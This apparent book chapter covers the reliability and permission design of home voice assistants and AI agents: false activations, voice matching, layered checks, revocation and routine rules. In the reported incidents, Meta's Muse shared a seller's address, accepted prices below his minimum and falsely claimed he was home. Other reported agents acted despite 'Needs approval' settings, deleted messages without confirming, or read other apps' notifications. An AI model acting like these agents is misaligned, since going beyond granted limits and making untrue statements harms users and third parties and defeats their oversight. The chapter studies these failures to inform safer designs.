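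Schönherr and colleagues played 13 day-long samples of television, news, read speech and dinner conversation to 11 smart speakers. They replayed every suspected trigger ten times and kept only those they could confirm. The 312 hours of audio produced 100 false triggers for "Alexa", 23 for Google's wake words, 9 for "Hey Siri" and 198 for Cortana. Many came from phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa". Six hours of noise without speech produced no false triggers.

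The two studies disagree about the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues measured 0.38 false activations an hour, while the other study counted nine in 312 hours, or about 0.03 an hour. Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted. When Dubois and colleagues repeated their experiments, most false activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so a study that counts only repeatable ones will find fewer. The recordings and software versions also differed.

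Both studies are six years old, and no comparable independent count seems to exist for speakers on sale in 2026. The closest recent figures come from the non-commercial detector that Kim and colleagues tested on recorded speech. It activated by mistake 0.47 times an hour and missed 4.5% of genuine wake words. A smaller version activated by mistake 0.26 times an hour but missed 6.7%. These are two models rather than one model at two thresholds, but the designer still has to choose between more false activations and more missed wake words.

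### From a false activation to an unwanted action

Suppose a household's smart speaker activates by mistake once a day, and the assistant treats one in 200 of those activations as a command. That gives 365/200, or about 1.8 unintended actions a year. The table keeps the one in 200, which is an invented number, but replaces the once-a-day figure with measured rates for a family that has television or similar speech playing for two and a half hours a day.

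| Source of the rate | False activations per hour | Per day | Unintended actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, Google speaker, one show | 0.95 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, larger model | 0.47 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Dubois and colleagues, worst devices, all shows | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Schönherr and colleagues, "Alexa" | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Schönherr and colleagues, Google | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
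| Schönherr and colleagues, "Hey Siri" | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One false activation a day is thus a plausible estimate for the weaker detectors but too high for the better ones. The estimate that the assistant acts on one in 200 false activations is less certain. An assistant that accepted only fixed phrases ignored most stray speech, but a model that can act on "I'm about to cook dinner" can also act on a line from a cooking show. If it acted on one false activation in 20, the household would have 18 unintended actions a year instead of 1.8.

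Most of these unwanted actions would be trivial. But if a million households each had 1.8 of them a year, and one in 100 of those actions involved a front door, there would be about 18,000 unwanted door commands a year.

The assistant can test for intent again once it has a transcript. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a check at Samsung that uses the words, the sound and what the device was doing. The test set contained 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, and human annotators had labeled 1,309 of them unintended. The check blocks a request when its confidence that the request was unintended reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, it caught 41% of the unintended activations, but wrongly blocked 2% of clear requests and 6.5% of requests with noise or other problems. At 0.95, it blocked none of the 100 clear requests but caught only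 18% of the unintended activations.

A 41% reduction would still leave about 1.1 of the 1.8 unintended actions. The 41% may also be too high, because some of the tested interactions were also used to train the check. The check learns from people's reactions, including cancellations, repeated requests and silence. Silence is ambiguous because it may or may not mean that Nora is satisfied. It is safer to use such signals to make the assistant stricter than to make it accept more speech as commands.

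### Requests without a wake word

Some assistants accept follow-up requests without the wake word, so they must tell from the speech itself whether someone is addressing them. Engineers call this *device-directed speech detection*. Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) reduced a small detector's error rate by 26% for requests with a wake word and 19% for follow-ups without one (*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*).

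Most speech in a home isn't addressed to the assistant. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) uses an illustrative estimate of 100 speech segments an hour, of which about 8% address the device. A detector that misclassified 5% of each kind would accept 7.6 of the eight requests and 4.6 of the other 92 segments, so 38% of the segments it accepted would not have been meant for the device. A follow-up mode should therefore close after a few seconds, and a command given in that mode should never be enough to unlock a door.

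*SELMA* (2025) found that one model handling wake words, device-directed speech and transcription outperformed separate specialized systems. But if one model does all three jobs, a single misunderstanding can pass every check.

### Lawsuits and the Ray-Ban Meta recordings

A false activation can harm people even if the assistant takes no action. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its Assistant recorded private conversations after mistaken activations and that Google used them for targeted advertising, according to Reuters' *Google settles Google Assistant privacy lawsuit for $68 million* (2026). The parties filed the deal on January 23, 2026, subject to a judge's approval. The class had about 30 million members, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*.

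Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement over Siri in December 2024. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that Google denied wrongdoing, and TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations* reports that Apple did too. The settlements show that false activations can be expensive for a manufacturer, but they do not prove the allegations or establish how often the devices activated by mistake.

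The Ray-Ban Meta case of October 2026 is more recent and less clear. *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an owner's account of finding ordinary conversations saved as audio and transcripts in the Meta AI app. The owner said this had happened with three pairs of glasses from two generations, starting after a firmware update, and that the setting for follow-ups without "Hey Meta" was off. Several other owners described similar activations. One mentioned phone calls and dictation, according to Cybernews' *Meta responds to claims its smart glasses were capturing conversations without asking*. Android Authority, which published Keverenge's article, couldn't reproduce the fault and found no evidence that it was widespread.

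Meta told Android Authority, "This issue has been resolved," and added that people can review and delete their voice logs. It did not disclose the cause or the number of devices affected, and did not confirm a link to the firmware, according to UA.News' *Meta says it fixed Ray-Ban Meta conversation recording glitch*, which relays an Ars Technica report. TechSpot's headline, *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026), therefore goes further than Meta's statement.

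In May, owners had complained of the opposite error, saying that "Hey Meta" often took two tries after an earlier update (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Lowering the detection threshold to fix that would cause more false activations, but nothing published shows that Meta did so. Meta could probably work out how common false activations were, because its 2025 policy was to store "false wakes" for up to 90 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default*.

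### What a voice match can establish

Speaker recognition compares a voice with stored profiles. It can mistake someone else for Nora (a *false accept*) or fail to recognize her, perhaps because she has a cold (a *false reject*). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

Published error rates for speaker recognition in home assistants are hard to find, so suppose that the software fails to recognize an enrolled voice 5% of the time and mistakes Ida for a parent 2% of the time. If the household blocks voices that match Ida's from controlling the oven, she gets through on one try in 20, and a friend without a voice profile always gets through. If the household instead allows only voices that match a parent's, Ida gets through on one try in 50, and the assistant usually refuses the friend. It also refuses a parent once in 20 requests, but that parent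 can walk to the oven and use its controls.

Limiting attempts also matters, because a child who tries 20 times has about a one in three chance of getting through if the errors are independent. The software must also be able to classify a voice as unknown. If it always picks the closest profile, it will identify Nora's father, who has no profile, as somebody else.

Many households won't have a profile for everyone. *Why Smart Speakers Need an Interaction Redesign After Adding LLMs*, a blog post, cites a 2019 survey of 116 smart-speaker users who rarely used the multi-user features, and a 2021 study in which guests and housemates used speakers without the owner's explicit authorization. Both studies are small and old, but the problem is hard to avoid when the microphone is in a shared kitchen. By default, a guest should be able to control lights and music and ask general questions, but have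 no access to calendars, messages or purchases.

Most devices with a wake word use voice recognition to identify a person but not to authenticate them, according to *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025). That is good enough for choosing Nora's playlist but weak protection for her door, because a similar voice, a recording or an imitation can also match her profile. Researchers are working on *liveness detection*, which tries to tell a person in the room from a loudspeaker, and *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes one such system for smart speakers. More generally, an assistant can mistake outside text or sound for its user's instruction.

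Television is partly a separate problem because the manufacturer can know some broadcasts in advance. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and checked sounds against them before uploading anything, while the cloud held a larger set. The method can't cover a film or a neighbor's radio, and the researchers also saw it report matches with advertisements that weren't in its database. A rule that requires a parent's voice will stop most of the broadcast commands that fingerprinting misses.

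Even a perfect voice match wouldn't show that Nora meant to give a command. She may be reading a message aloud to Tomas, or telling someone on the phone to unlock their own door. A match also wouldn't show that the speaker has authority to give the command. Even if the assistant always recognizes her father, it still needs a household rule on whether he may order groceries from her account. Identity, intent and authority need separate checks, because passing one is no evidence of passing the others.

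### When the assistant infers presence, activity or need

An inferred trigger has no speaker to recognize, so its reliability depends on how well the assistant guesses. A typical motion sensor reacts to warm bodies that move, so it barely detects a sleeping person. A phone's location shows where the phone is, which may not be where its owner is. To infer an activity, the assistant has to interpret what it senses, for example by taking clattering in the kitchen to mean that someone is cooking. Need is even harder to infer because it depends on plans and wishes, which no sensor measures.

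The same readings can justify different conclusions on different days. Let *h* be the chance that someone is at home when both parents' phones are away. Let *a* be the chance of an hour without motion if someone is there, and *b* the chance if the house is empty. After an hour without motion, the probability that someone is at home is

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

On a weekday, the invented values h = 20%, a = 10% and b = 98% give a probability of about 2.5% that someone is home. On a weekend, Nora's father is often there and likes to nap, so h might be 60% and a might be 30%. The probability then rises to about 31%, though the sensor readings are the same. If the family wants the heating lowered whenever the house is empty, then under the earlier thermostat thresholds the assistant should lower it on the weekday and ask first at the weekend.

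Software often acts on a wrong inference because it has discarded the uncertainty. One program estimates that the house is probably empty and stores the word "away". Other programs treat "away" as a fact, and one turns off the oven while another locks the door. Any error also affects routines that use this value as a condition. The program should pass on the probability, the evidence behind it and the time of the last reading, so that locking the door can require more certainty than switching the lights.

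Errors also accumulate when one guess depends on another. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a diary study of smart-speaker users in Saudi Arabia, asked participants what they would do if their speaker overheard talk of a family gathering and ordered food for it. Suppose the assistant has a 95% chance of transcribing the talk correctly. If it does, suppose there is a 90% chance that this family is hosting, then a 70% chance that they want to buy food, and then an 80% chance that the assistant chooses the right food and date. The whole order would be right only about 48% of the time, even though each step is likely to be right. Suggesting a shopping list instead would give the family most of the benefit without spending their money.

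There seem to be no measured error rates available for these inferences in ordinary homes. Until a manufacturer has some, it should treat its system's confidence scores as unproven and test them against what the residents report.

### Checks for each level of harm

The checks below add to the household's earlier rules for spoken requests by requiring evidence of who gave a command and whether they meant it. The household's limits on inferred actions stay the same. Each stricter row includes the checks in the rows above it.

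| Level of harm | Evidence that someone meant it | Evidence of who it was |
|---|---|---|
| Slight: lights, thermostat between 16 and 22 °C | Wake word, or a follow-up within a few seconds | None; guests may ask |
| Moderate: oven, locking the door, groceries up to $50 a week | Wake word in the same request, the device or purchase named, and a second check on the transcript | A parent's voice to turn on the oven or order; anyone may turn off the oven or lock the door |
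| Serious: unlocking the door, messages, larger orders, changed permissions | A confirmation that names the action | A parent's voice plus a second proof, such as approval on a phone |

For oven requests, the assistant should also check which smart speaker picked up the request. Someone in the kitchen can see whether a child is standing by the stove, but someone in the hall may not be able to, so the assistant should ask a question before acting on a request from there.

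The assistant's response to a failed check should depend on which check failed. If the speech probably wasn't meant for the assistant, it should stay silent, because replying to the television would interrupt people again. If someone clearly asked for the oven but the voice didn't match a parent's, the assistant should say that it didn't recognize the voice as a parent's. Nora can then repeat the request or turn the knob herself.

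## Grant permissions, keep them narrow and withdraw them

Even when the assistant knows that Nora gave a command and meant it, the permission check can only be as precise as the permission itself. "The assistant may order groceries" leaves open how much it may spend, at which shop and for how long, so the model has to guess.

### The seven parts of a permission

A well-formed permission states who may act, which action they may take, on what object, with which data, toward whom, up to what limit and until when. "Who" includes both the program and the people whose requests it may follow. For grocery orders, Nora and Tomas might agree on this:

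| Part | Permission for grocery orders |
|---|---|
| Who | The assistant, when Nora or Tomas asks or a routine they both approved runs |
| Action | Place an order, but not start a subscription or add a payment card |
| Object | Food and cleaning products, but no alcohol or medicine |
| Data | The shopping list, past orders and the home address |
| Toward whom | One named supermarket, delivering to the home address |
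| Limit | $50 a week for all orders together, including fees |
| Until | Thirteen weeks from today |

The executor should enforce the limit, because a language model may lose track of earlier orders. If Tomas spends $32 on Monday and Nora asks for $21 of food on Thursday, the total would reach $53, which is over the limit, so the assistant asks her before ordering. The executor also has to reserve the money before it sends an order. Otherwise Nora in the kitchen and Tomas in the hall could each order $30 of food at the same moment, and both orders would go through even though together they exceed the limit.

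This permission lets the assistant spend up to $50 a week for thirteen weeks, or $650 in total, without asking. If the permission had no end date, the total would have no limit.

People easily forget the part of a permission that covers data. If the assistant read Nora's calendar, it could better estimate the number of dinner guests, but it would also read about her medical appointments, which it doesn't need to know about to buy milk.

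If part of a permission is missing, the system should ask the user instead of assuming the widest meaning. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes software that asks the user when no rule covers an action and follows the strictest rule when several apply.

Someone also has to translate a permission from plain words into commands that the executor can check. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can write that an agent may see the calendar for July. A language model turns this into a formal permission, which the user reviews before it takes effect. Yan's software uses a language model to label what each tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. On 100 tools that the model had not seen, it matched human annotators on the main action for 90% but on the full set of actions for only 69%. Yan deliberately included difficult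 tools, but a tool that can both read and delete might still get only one of the two labels. The household's graded list of commands doesn't depend on such labels.

### The Muse incident of September 2026

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. He had given a pickup address for buyers, and it became part of a reply template, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse offered him one-time or permanent permission to send messages. He chose "Allow Always", which approved automatic replies to anyone interested in his listings.

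A buyer then asked about a keyboard. Muse sent him Robb's address and accepted a price that Robb considered too low. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*. He arrived at about 9:15, and nobody came down. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that at 9:27 he received an automatic reply that Robb was there. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to him in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

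Robb first said that he had not approved sharing his address or making the sale. After going through the records with Meta's staff, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always". He had still expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

In its message to Robb, Muse blamed the automatic replies and proposed that they no longer include a statement that he was home when Muse couldn't verify it. A language model wrote that explanation after the event, so it is weaker evidence of the cause than a log would be.

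SMARTmania reports that Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy rules Robb had set. Robb says the company also promised to explain the scope of such permissions more clearly. But Meta acknowledged an error over another item, for which Muse had apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum.

Robb's and Meta's accounts can both be true. The permission covered sending messages, and Robb didn't know that this included closing a sale. The table compares what he seems to have granted with a narrower permission.

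| Part | What Robb seems to have granted | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Muse, writing as Robb | Muse, with its messages labeled as automatic |
| Action | Send messages | Answer questions, but ask Robb before accepting an offer or a pickup time |
| Object | His Marketplace listings | The same |
| Data | The reply template, including his address | The description and price of the item |
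| Toward whom | Anyone who wrote to him | The address goes only to a buyer Robb has accepted |
| Limit | A minimum price for at least one item, which Muse apparently ignored | A minimum price that the executor enforces |
| Until | Always | The end of the one-day experiment |

The most important omission for Robb's safety was a condition on who could receive the address. With that condition, Muse could still have agreed to a bad price, but the buyer wouldn't have known where to go. Permission to "send messages" was also too broad, because a message can accept an offer, disclose an address or claim that someone is home.

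Limits on messages are hard to enforce for the same reason. An executor can check the price in an "accept offer" command against a minimum, but the model can also accept an offer in a chat message, which it can word in many ways. Keeping sensitive details from the model is safer. According to PPC Land, Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. A product could treat home addresses the same way. The agent would write a placeholder, and the executor would insert the address once the seller had approved the buyer.

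Robb responded by telling Muse not to agree to another pickup without checking with him, but a model may misread or lose such an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. When a user gives this kind of instruction, the product should change the stored permission and show the user the change. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which was a more dependable remedy.

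The buyer lost an evening because of a permission he had never seen. Robb proposed labeling such messages "Sent By Muse". With that label, the buyer would at least have known that the assurance of Robb's presence came from software.

### How agents specify, derive and enforce permissions

Other products have similar gaps between what a setting seems to mean and what the agent does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and tests five commercial agents. It distinguishes three stages. In *specification*, the user states what the agent may do. In *derivation*, the system turns this into an internal rule, and in *enforcement* it applies the rule to an action. Each stage can fail separately. Nora might choose "ask first", the system might store this as "ask unless her request implies consent", and a reviewer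 might then find consent where there was none.

The proposals specify permissions in very different ways. Six let the user write them in ordinary language, while five take no explicit permissions and have an AI model predict them from the request or the situation. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", and one accepts program code. To enforce permissions, 12 of the 21 proposals rely on ordinary software or the user's own decisions, so an AI model doesn't have to judge each action. Michael and Roesner also checked whether the proposals required little effort from the user and whether their rules had a formal basis. No proposal met both criteria and also had predictable enforcement.

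Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. That would be awkward in a home, where an assistant may run for months without an obvious end to a session. Two other proposals learn from the user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or undo this learning. Six could be an undercount, since a research paper may leave out a settings page that isn't novel. But a builder who copies one of the other designs will have to add a way to withdraw permissions.

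Commercial agents mostly let users change their permissions, but the changes didn't always have the expected effect. Michael and Roesner created test accounts, granted access, assigned tasks, withdrew the access and tried again. In Anthropic's chatbot Claude, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The consequences were small, because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it, but the setting was misleading. The only stricter option was to block the tool.

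Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, had a more serious problem with withdrawing permissions. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to take back access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies they found were using the operating system's controls, where available, and removing the app.

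ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no such permissions, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. In a home, a speaker, a phone app and a routine may all control the same door lock, so the permission should be set on the lock. If it is set on the speaker, a command from the app can bypass it.

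Michael and Roesner also summarize a survey of 18 commercial web agents that Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. The survey found that permissions were too coarse, that options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and that what users approve while talking to an agent doesn't match what the system then allows. Robb's "Allow Always" is a clear example of this mismatch.

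None of these products was a home voice assistant, and Michael and Roesner warn that commercial agents change quickly. Their findings are most useful as a list of faults to look for.

### Whether people write rules that decide anything

Better settings help only if people use them to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

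The group with standing rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions. Its rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. The rules cut the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but they no longer reliably saved time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

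The 35 people had four rules each, but 114 of these 140 rules were "ask", which left the decision to the user. Together they faced 245 unwanted actions, and 148 of them (about 60%) went through. People approved 133 of those when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Approval fatigue alone doesn't explain this, since the people who were asked fewer questions approved more of the unwanted actions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't identify the cause. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake.

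"Ask" may also have been a sensible choice because one rule had to cover all spending, and someone who would allow a $10 purchase might refuse a $500 one. More people might choose "allow" if it came with a dollar limit, though this doesn't seem to have been tested yet.

A system can instead build rules from the user's answers. Brigham, Bagdasarian, Kohno and Roesner's *Janus* (July 2026) is a test environment for comparing permission designs on security and ease of use. It includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, *Janus*'s tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

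If Nora says "yes" to $12 of milk and bread, she hasn't agreed to groceries in general. When the assistant offers to remember her answer, it should fill in the seven parts based on that purchase (this shop, these products, up to $12 a week, for a month) and let her widen them. Muse let Robb choose only between one time and always.

### Perception and action as separate settings

The permissions discussed so far mostly cover what an assistant does, but an assistant that reacts to context also has to watch or listen before it can decide to act. Many products control both with a single setting for how "proactive" the assistant is. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) studied what happens when people can set them separately.

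The team began with a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, in which a hidden researcher plays the part of the AI. Fourteen participants thought aloud while exploring a public website with data on fatal police use of force in the United States. The researcher followed their screens and speech and sent help they hadn't requested. Participants took up the help in 38 of 70 cases. In the remaining cases it often came at a bad moment or was unwelcome, so the team let its later system stay silent, ask whether the person wants help, or help directly.

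That system, SpotMe, is a browser extension that uses screen activity, speech and input such as clicks. Users can set which of these it may perceive, how much it may do on its own and what kinds of help it may give. An audit page explains why it intervened and shows some of the times it considered helping but stayed silent.

Sixteen people tried SpotMe on the same website, inspected its decisions and then adjusted the settings. They could leave every source of perception on while restricting the system to asking or staying silent. When participants saw why it had stayed silent, they could understand the decision and disagree with it. Some also changed how they clicked, highlighted or spoke so that SpotMe could follow them better.

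The study shows that people can understand and use the two settings separately, but not how much perception they would accept at home. Participants worked on a researcher's computer by remote control, so their own files stayed private, and the team cleared the collected context after each session. They therefore risked very little by leaving everything on. Khan and colleagues also caution that they observed staged sessions and didn't demonstrate effects over the long term or in everyday use.

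Nora would learn from an entry such as "heard talk about dinner, did nothing" that the assistant had been listening in her kitchen, which she might otherwise never know. But if the entry included the conversation, the assistant would be storing private talk to explain why it hadn't used it. The assistant should record the time, the sensor and its reason for doing nothing, but not what was said.

A permission to perceive also needs to be limited to specific information. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Tests by Reuters with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute indicated that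 the access was continuing. Meta responded that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

The two sides disagree about whether the user had consented. Either way, a permission that covers all "notifications" is far too broad, because notifications can contain text from nearly every app on a phone. Nora could reasonably let an assistant see only the alerts from the supermarket's app.

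### Permissions in a shared home

Robb was the only person who could grant permissions to his agent, but Nora and Tomas share their agent with a child and a frequent guest. Research offers little help with this. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one considers malicious users in a multi-user setting. The arrangements below are judgments about the example household.

Many products have one owner account, which typically belongs to whoever installed the device. Having that account shouldn't give that person the right to decide for everyone. Only Nora should be able to let the assistant send messages from her account or use her phone's location. Both parents should have to agree to a permission that affects them both, such as one for the front door, but either should be able to withdraw it alone.

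When the parents disagree, the assistant can follow the stricter rule, as Yan's software does. If Tomas allows $50 of groceries a week and Nora allows $30, the limit is $30. This works for optional conveniences but not for things that people need. Tomas could set a maximum of 16 °C and make the house too cold for everyone else, or forbid all voice commands to the lock. Strict rules should therefore limit what the assistant does by itself, and never what a resident can do by hand, so the thermostat needs a working dial and the front door must open from the inside.

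Any permission beyond what every guest has should end with the visit. If Nora's father records a voice profile, he could also turn on the oven by voice from Friday afternoon to Sunday night. Since he comes most weekends, a parent could renew the permission with one tap. A permanent permission would also apply in the weeks when he isn't there, and to anyone whose voice the software mistakes for his.

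Ida should be able to do whatever a guest may do, and also call for help. She shouldn't be able to grant permissions, including permission for a friend to use the assistant. Her parents can grant her more as she grows older, so it makes sense for her permissions to expire on a fixed date such as her birthday. They should also decide what the assistant records about her. They should tell her what it records, because a ten-year-old may well assume that a speaker picks up only what she says to it.

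The hardest case is a person who uses the assistant to control their partner. If Tomas held the only owner account, he could read Nora's requests, see when the door opened, follow her phone, and turn off the heating from his office. Voice matching wouldn't stop him, because he is an authorized user. Each adult therefore needs rights that the other can't remove. These include access to their own data, a way to stop sharing their location and voice, and an audible or visible sign whenever someone operates the home from outside.

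Notices about permissions can be dangerous when one partner is violent. Telling both parents about every new permission protects Nora if Tomas secretly gives himself more access. But announcing that Nora has stopped sharing her location may warn a violent partner that she is about to leave. The assistant should therefore notify both parents when someone gains access to another person's data or devices, but not when someone withdraws access to their own data. Tomas's phone could show her location as "unavailable", as it would if her battery were flat. This is imperfect, because he may still ask about it. A manufacturer should work out these details with organizations that support victims of abuse before it sells the product.

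### Withdrawing access

The household requires a parent's voice and a second proof before anyone changes a permission. That check is right for granting permissions, but any resident should usually be able to withdraw one with a single sentence, because a mistaken withdrawal does little harm beyond the trouble of granting the permission again. Withdrawing a permission that keeps the home safe, such as the one to turn off a forgotten oven, should still require the full check.

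A withdrawal should apply from the next command onward, including commands in tasks the assistant has already planned. If the assistant prepares Thursday's grocery order on Monday and Nora withdraws the permission on Wednesday, a check made only on Monday would let the order through. The executor therefore has to check the permission immediately before each command. Stopping a command that is already running is a separate problem.

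Overlapping permissions can also preserve access after one is withdrawn. In *AC4A*, two permissions may cover the same calendar entries, and removing one leaves those entries readable through the other. The user has to keep track of such overlaps, which is a lot to expect of someone talking to a speaker. If Nora withdraws the grocery permission but another one allows household purchases under $20, the assistant can still buy milk. It should tell her what it can still do: "I won't order groceries anymore, but I can still buy household items under $20. Should I stop that too?"

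Nora can verify the result the way Michael and Roesner did, by repeating the request to see whether the assistant refuses and then checking whether the settings show the change.

Even a complete withdrawal only stops the assistant from reading more. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all its past transactions in less than a second. Even if access is withdrawn later, there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. An early end date therefore limits actions much better than it limits reading. If Nora's calendar goes back five years, permission to read it for an hour exposes five years of appointments.

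Information the assistant has read can remain in several places. Suppose it found a weekly physiotherapy appointment in Nora's calendar. The text may remain in a stored conversation, and the assistant may have saved a note that she is out on Tuesdays. It may also have combined the note with motion readings and concluded that the house is empty then. After she withdraws access to the calendar, the assistant could still use that conclusion to turn down the heating every Tuesday.

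"Stop reading my calendar" and "forget what you learned from it" are separate requests, and the assistant should offer the second whenever someone makes the first. It can forget reliably only if each stored note is labeled with its source and each conclusion inherits the labels of the notes it was drawn from. Otherwise, the software can't identify what came from the calendar.

Existing agents offer some of these controls. Users of OpenAI's dots can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent received earlier. OpenAI lets people request deletion, though their rights depend on where they live. Muse lets users delete their message history and some other information. Bagheri says it can be unclear how developers store older data, so a user may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone.

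Deletion also can't erase what other people already know. The man who came for the keyboard still knows where Robb lives. When Tomas lets an agent read his inbox, it reads what his friends and relatives wrote to him, although none of them agreed to this or can withdraw the permission.

The most effective protection is to give the assistant less to read from the start. To avoid scheduling a grocery delivery when nobody is home, the assistant only needs to know whether Nora is free on Tuesday at four. The calendar software can return "busy" without sharing the word "physiotherapy", so the assistant has no appointment details to delete later.

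## Write routines that do what their owner expects

A routine gives an AI permission to act whenever a trigger occurs, so a mistake in the rule repeats until somebody notices it. Many of these mistakes come from confusing two kinds of condition that sound almost the same in everyday speech.

### Events, states and actions that don't end by themselves

A routine has a trigger, one or more actions and sometimes a condition that must hold when the trigger occurs. In the timed version of Tomas's "good night", the trigger is the clock reaching 11 p.m., and the condition is that nobody has said "good night" that evening. If so, the routine runs its four actions, from locking the door to lowering the thermostat. Researchers call writing such rules *trigger-action programming*.

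An *event*, such as the door opening, happens at one moment. A *state*, such as the door being open, lasts for a while, and software can check at any time whether it holds. Two rules for the hall light show the difference.

| What happens | "When the door opens, turn on the light" | "While the door is open, keep the light on" |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens at 7:00 | The light goes on | The light goes on |
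| Tomas switches the light off at 7:01, with the door still open | It stays off | It comes back on |
| The door closes at 7:02 | The light stays as it was | The light goes off |
| The door was already open when Tomas saved the rule | Nothing happens until it next opens | The light goes on at once |

The right-hand column is correct only if the software keeps checking the state and reverses the action when the state ends. A product that acted only once, when the state began, would leave the light off at 7:01. You can't tell from the rule's wording which of these a product does.

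The confusion matters more with a lock. If "11 p.m." is an event, the software locks the door once. If Tomas then unlocks it at 11:20 to take out the garbage and forgets to lock it again, it stays unlocked until morning. If "after 11 p.m." is a state in which the door must be locked, the door locks behind him as soon as he steps outside. He probably wants something in between, such as a door that locks at 11 and locks again once it has been shut for ten minutes.

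Actions also differ in how they end. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish instantaneous actions, such as sending an email, from extended ones, such as brewing coffee, which take time but finish by themselves. A *sustained* action, such as setting a thermostat, lasts until something changes it back. The "good night" routine doesn't raise the temperature in the morning, so the house stays at 17 °C until a person or another rule changes it.

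### How people misread rules

Huang and Cakmak tested these distinctions in two online studies. In the first, 60 people read short rules and chose from a list what would happen. When the trigger was an event, they expected the rule to start as soon as the event occurred in 76% of answers. When it was a state, they expected the rule to start as soon as the state began in only 37%, and many thought it could start at any time while the state lasted. People also disagreed about whether lights turned on by a rule would stay on. They chose this outcome in 56% of answers when the trigger was an event and 33% when it was a state.

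In the second study, 42 people built rules themselves, using an interface modeled on IFTTT, an online service that connects apps and devices through if-then rules. One task was to write a rule that emailed them on days when they reached work by nine. Half of them wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". That rule runs only if both events happen at the same moment, so it would almost never run, and it would miss days when they arrived early. In a heating task, 33 people wrote a rule that set the thermostat to 72 °F in cold weather, but only six of them added a rule to turn it off again.

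The answers about a front door are the most worrying. Huang and Cakmak described a rule that briefly unlocks the door if someone rings the bell and it is 3 p.m. They asked whether people would use it to let in visitors they expected at three. Only 13 of the 42 said no. The others thought the visitors would ring at exactly the right moment or the system would allow some leeway.

The participants were paid online workers carrying out someone else's wishes, and the results may depend on the exact wording. The studies are eleven years old, but their age matters less than it would for a study of speech recognition, because the confusion is about what "if" and "when" mean.

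Reading a rule carefully may not reveal its faults either. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes a study in which 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a fault from one of ten classes, involving timing, the order of steps or mistaken expectations. For most classes, people predicted the behavior less accurately when the rule contained the fault.

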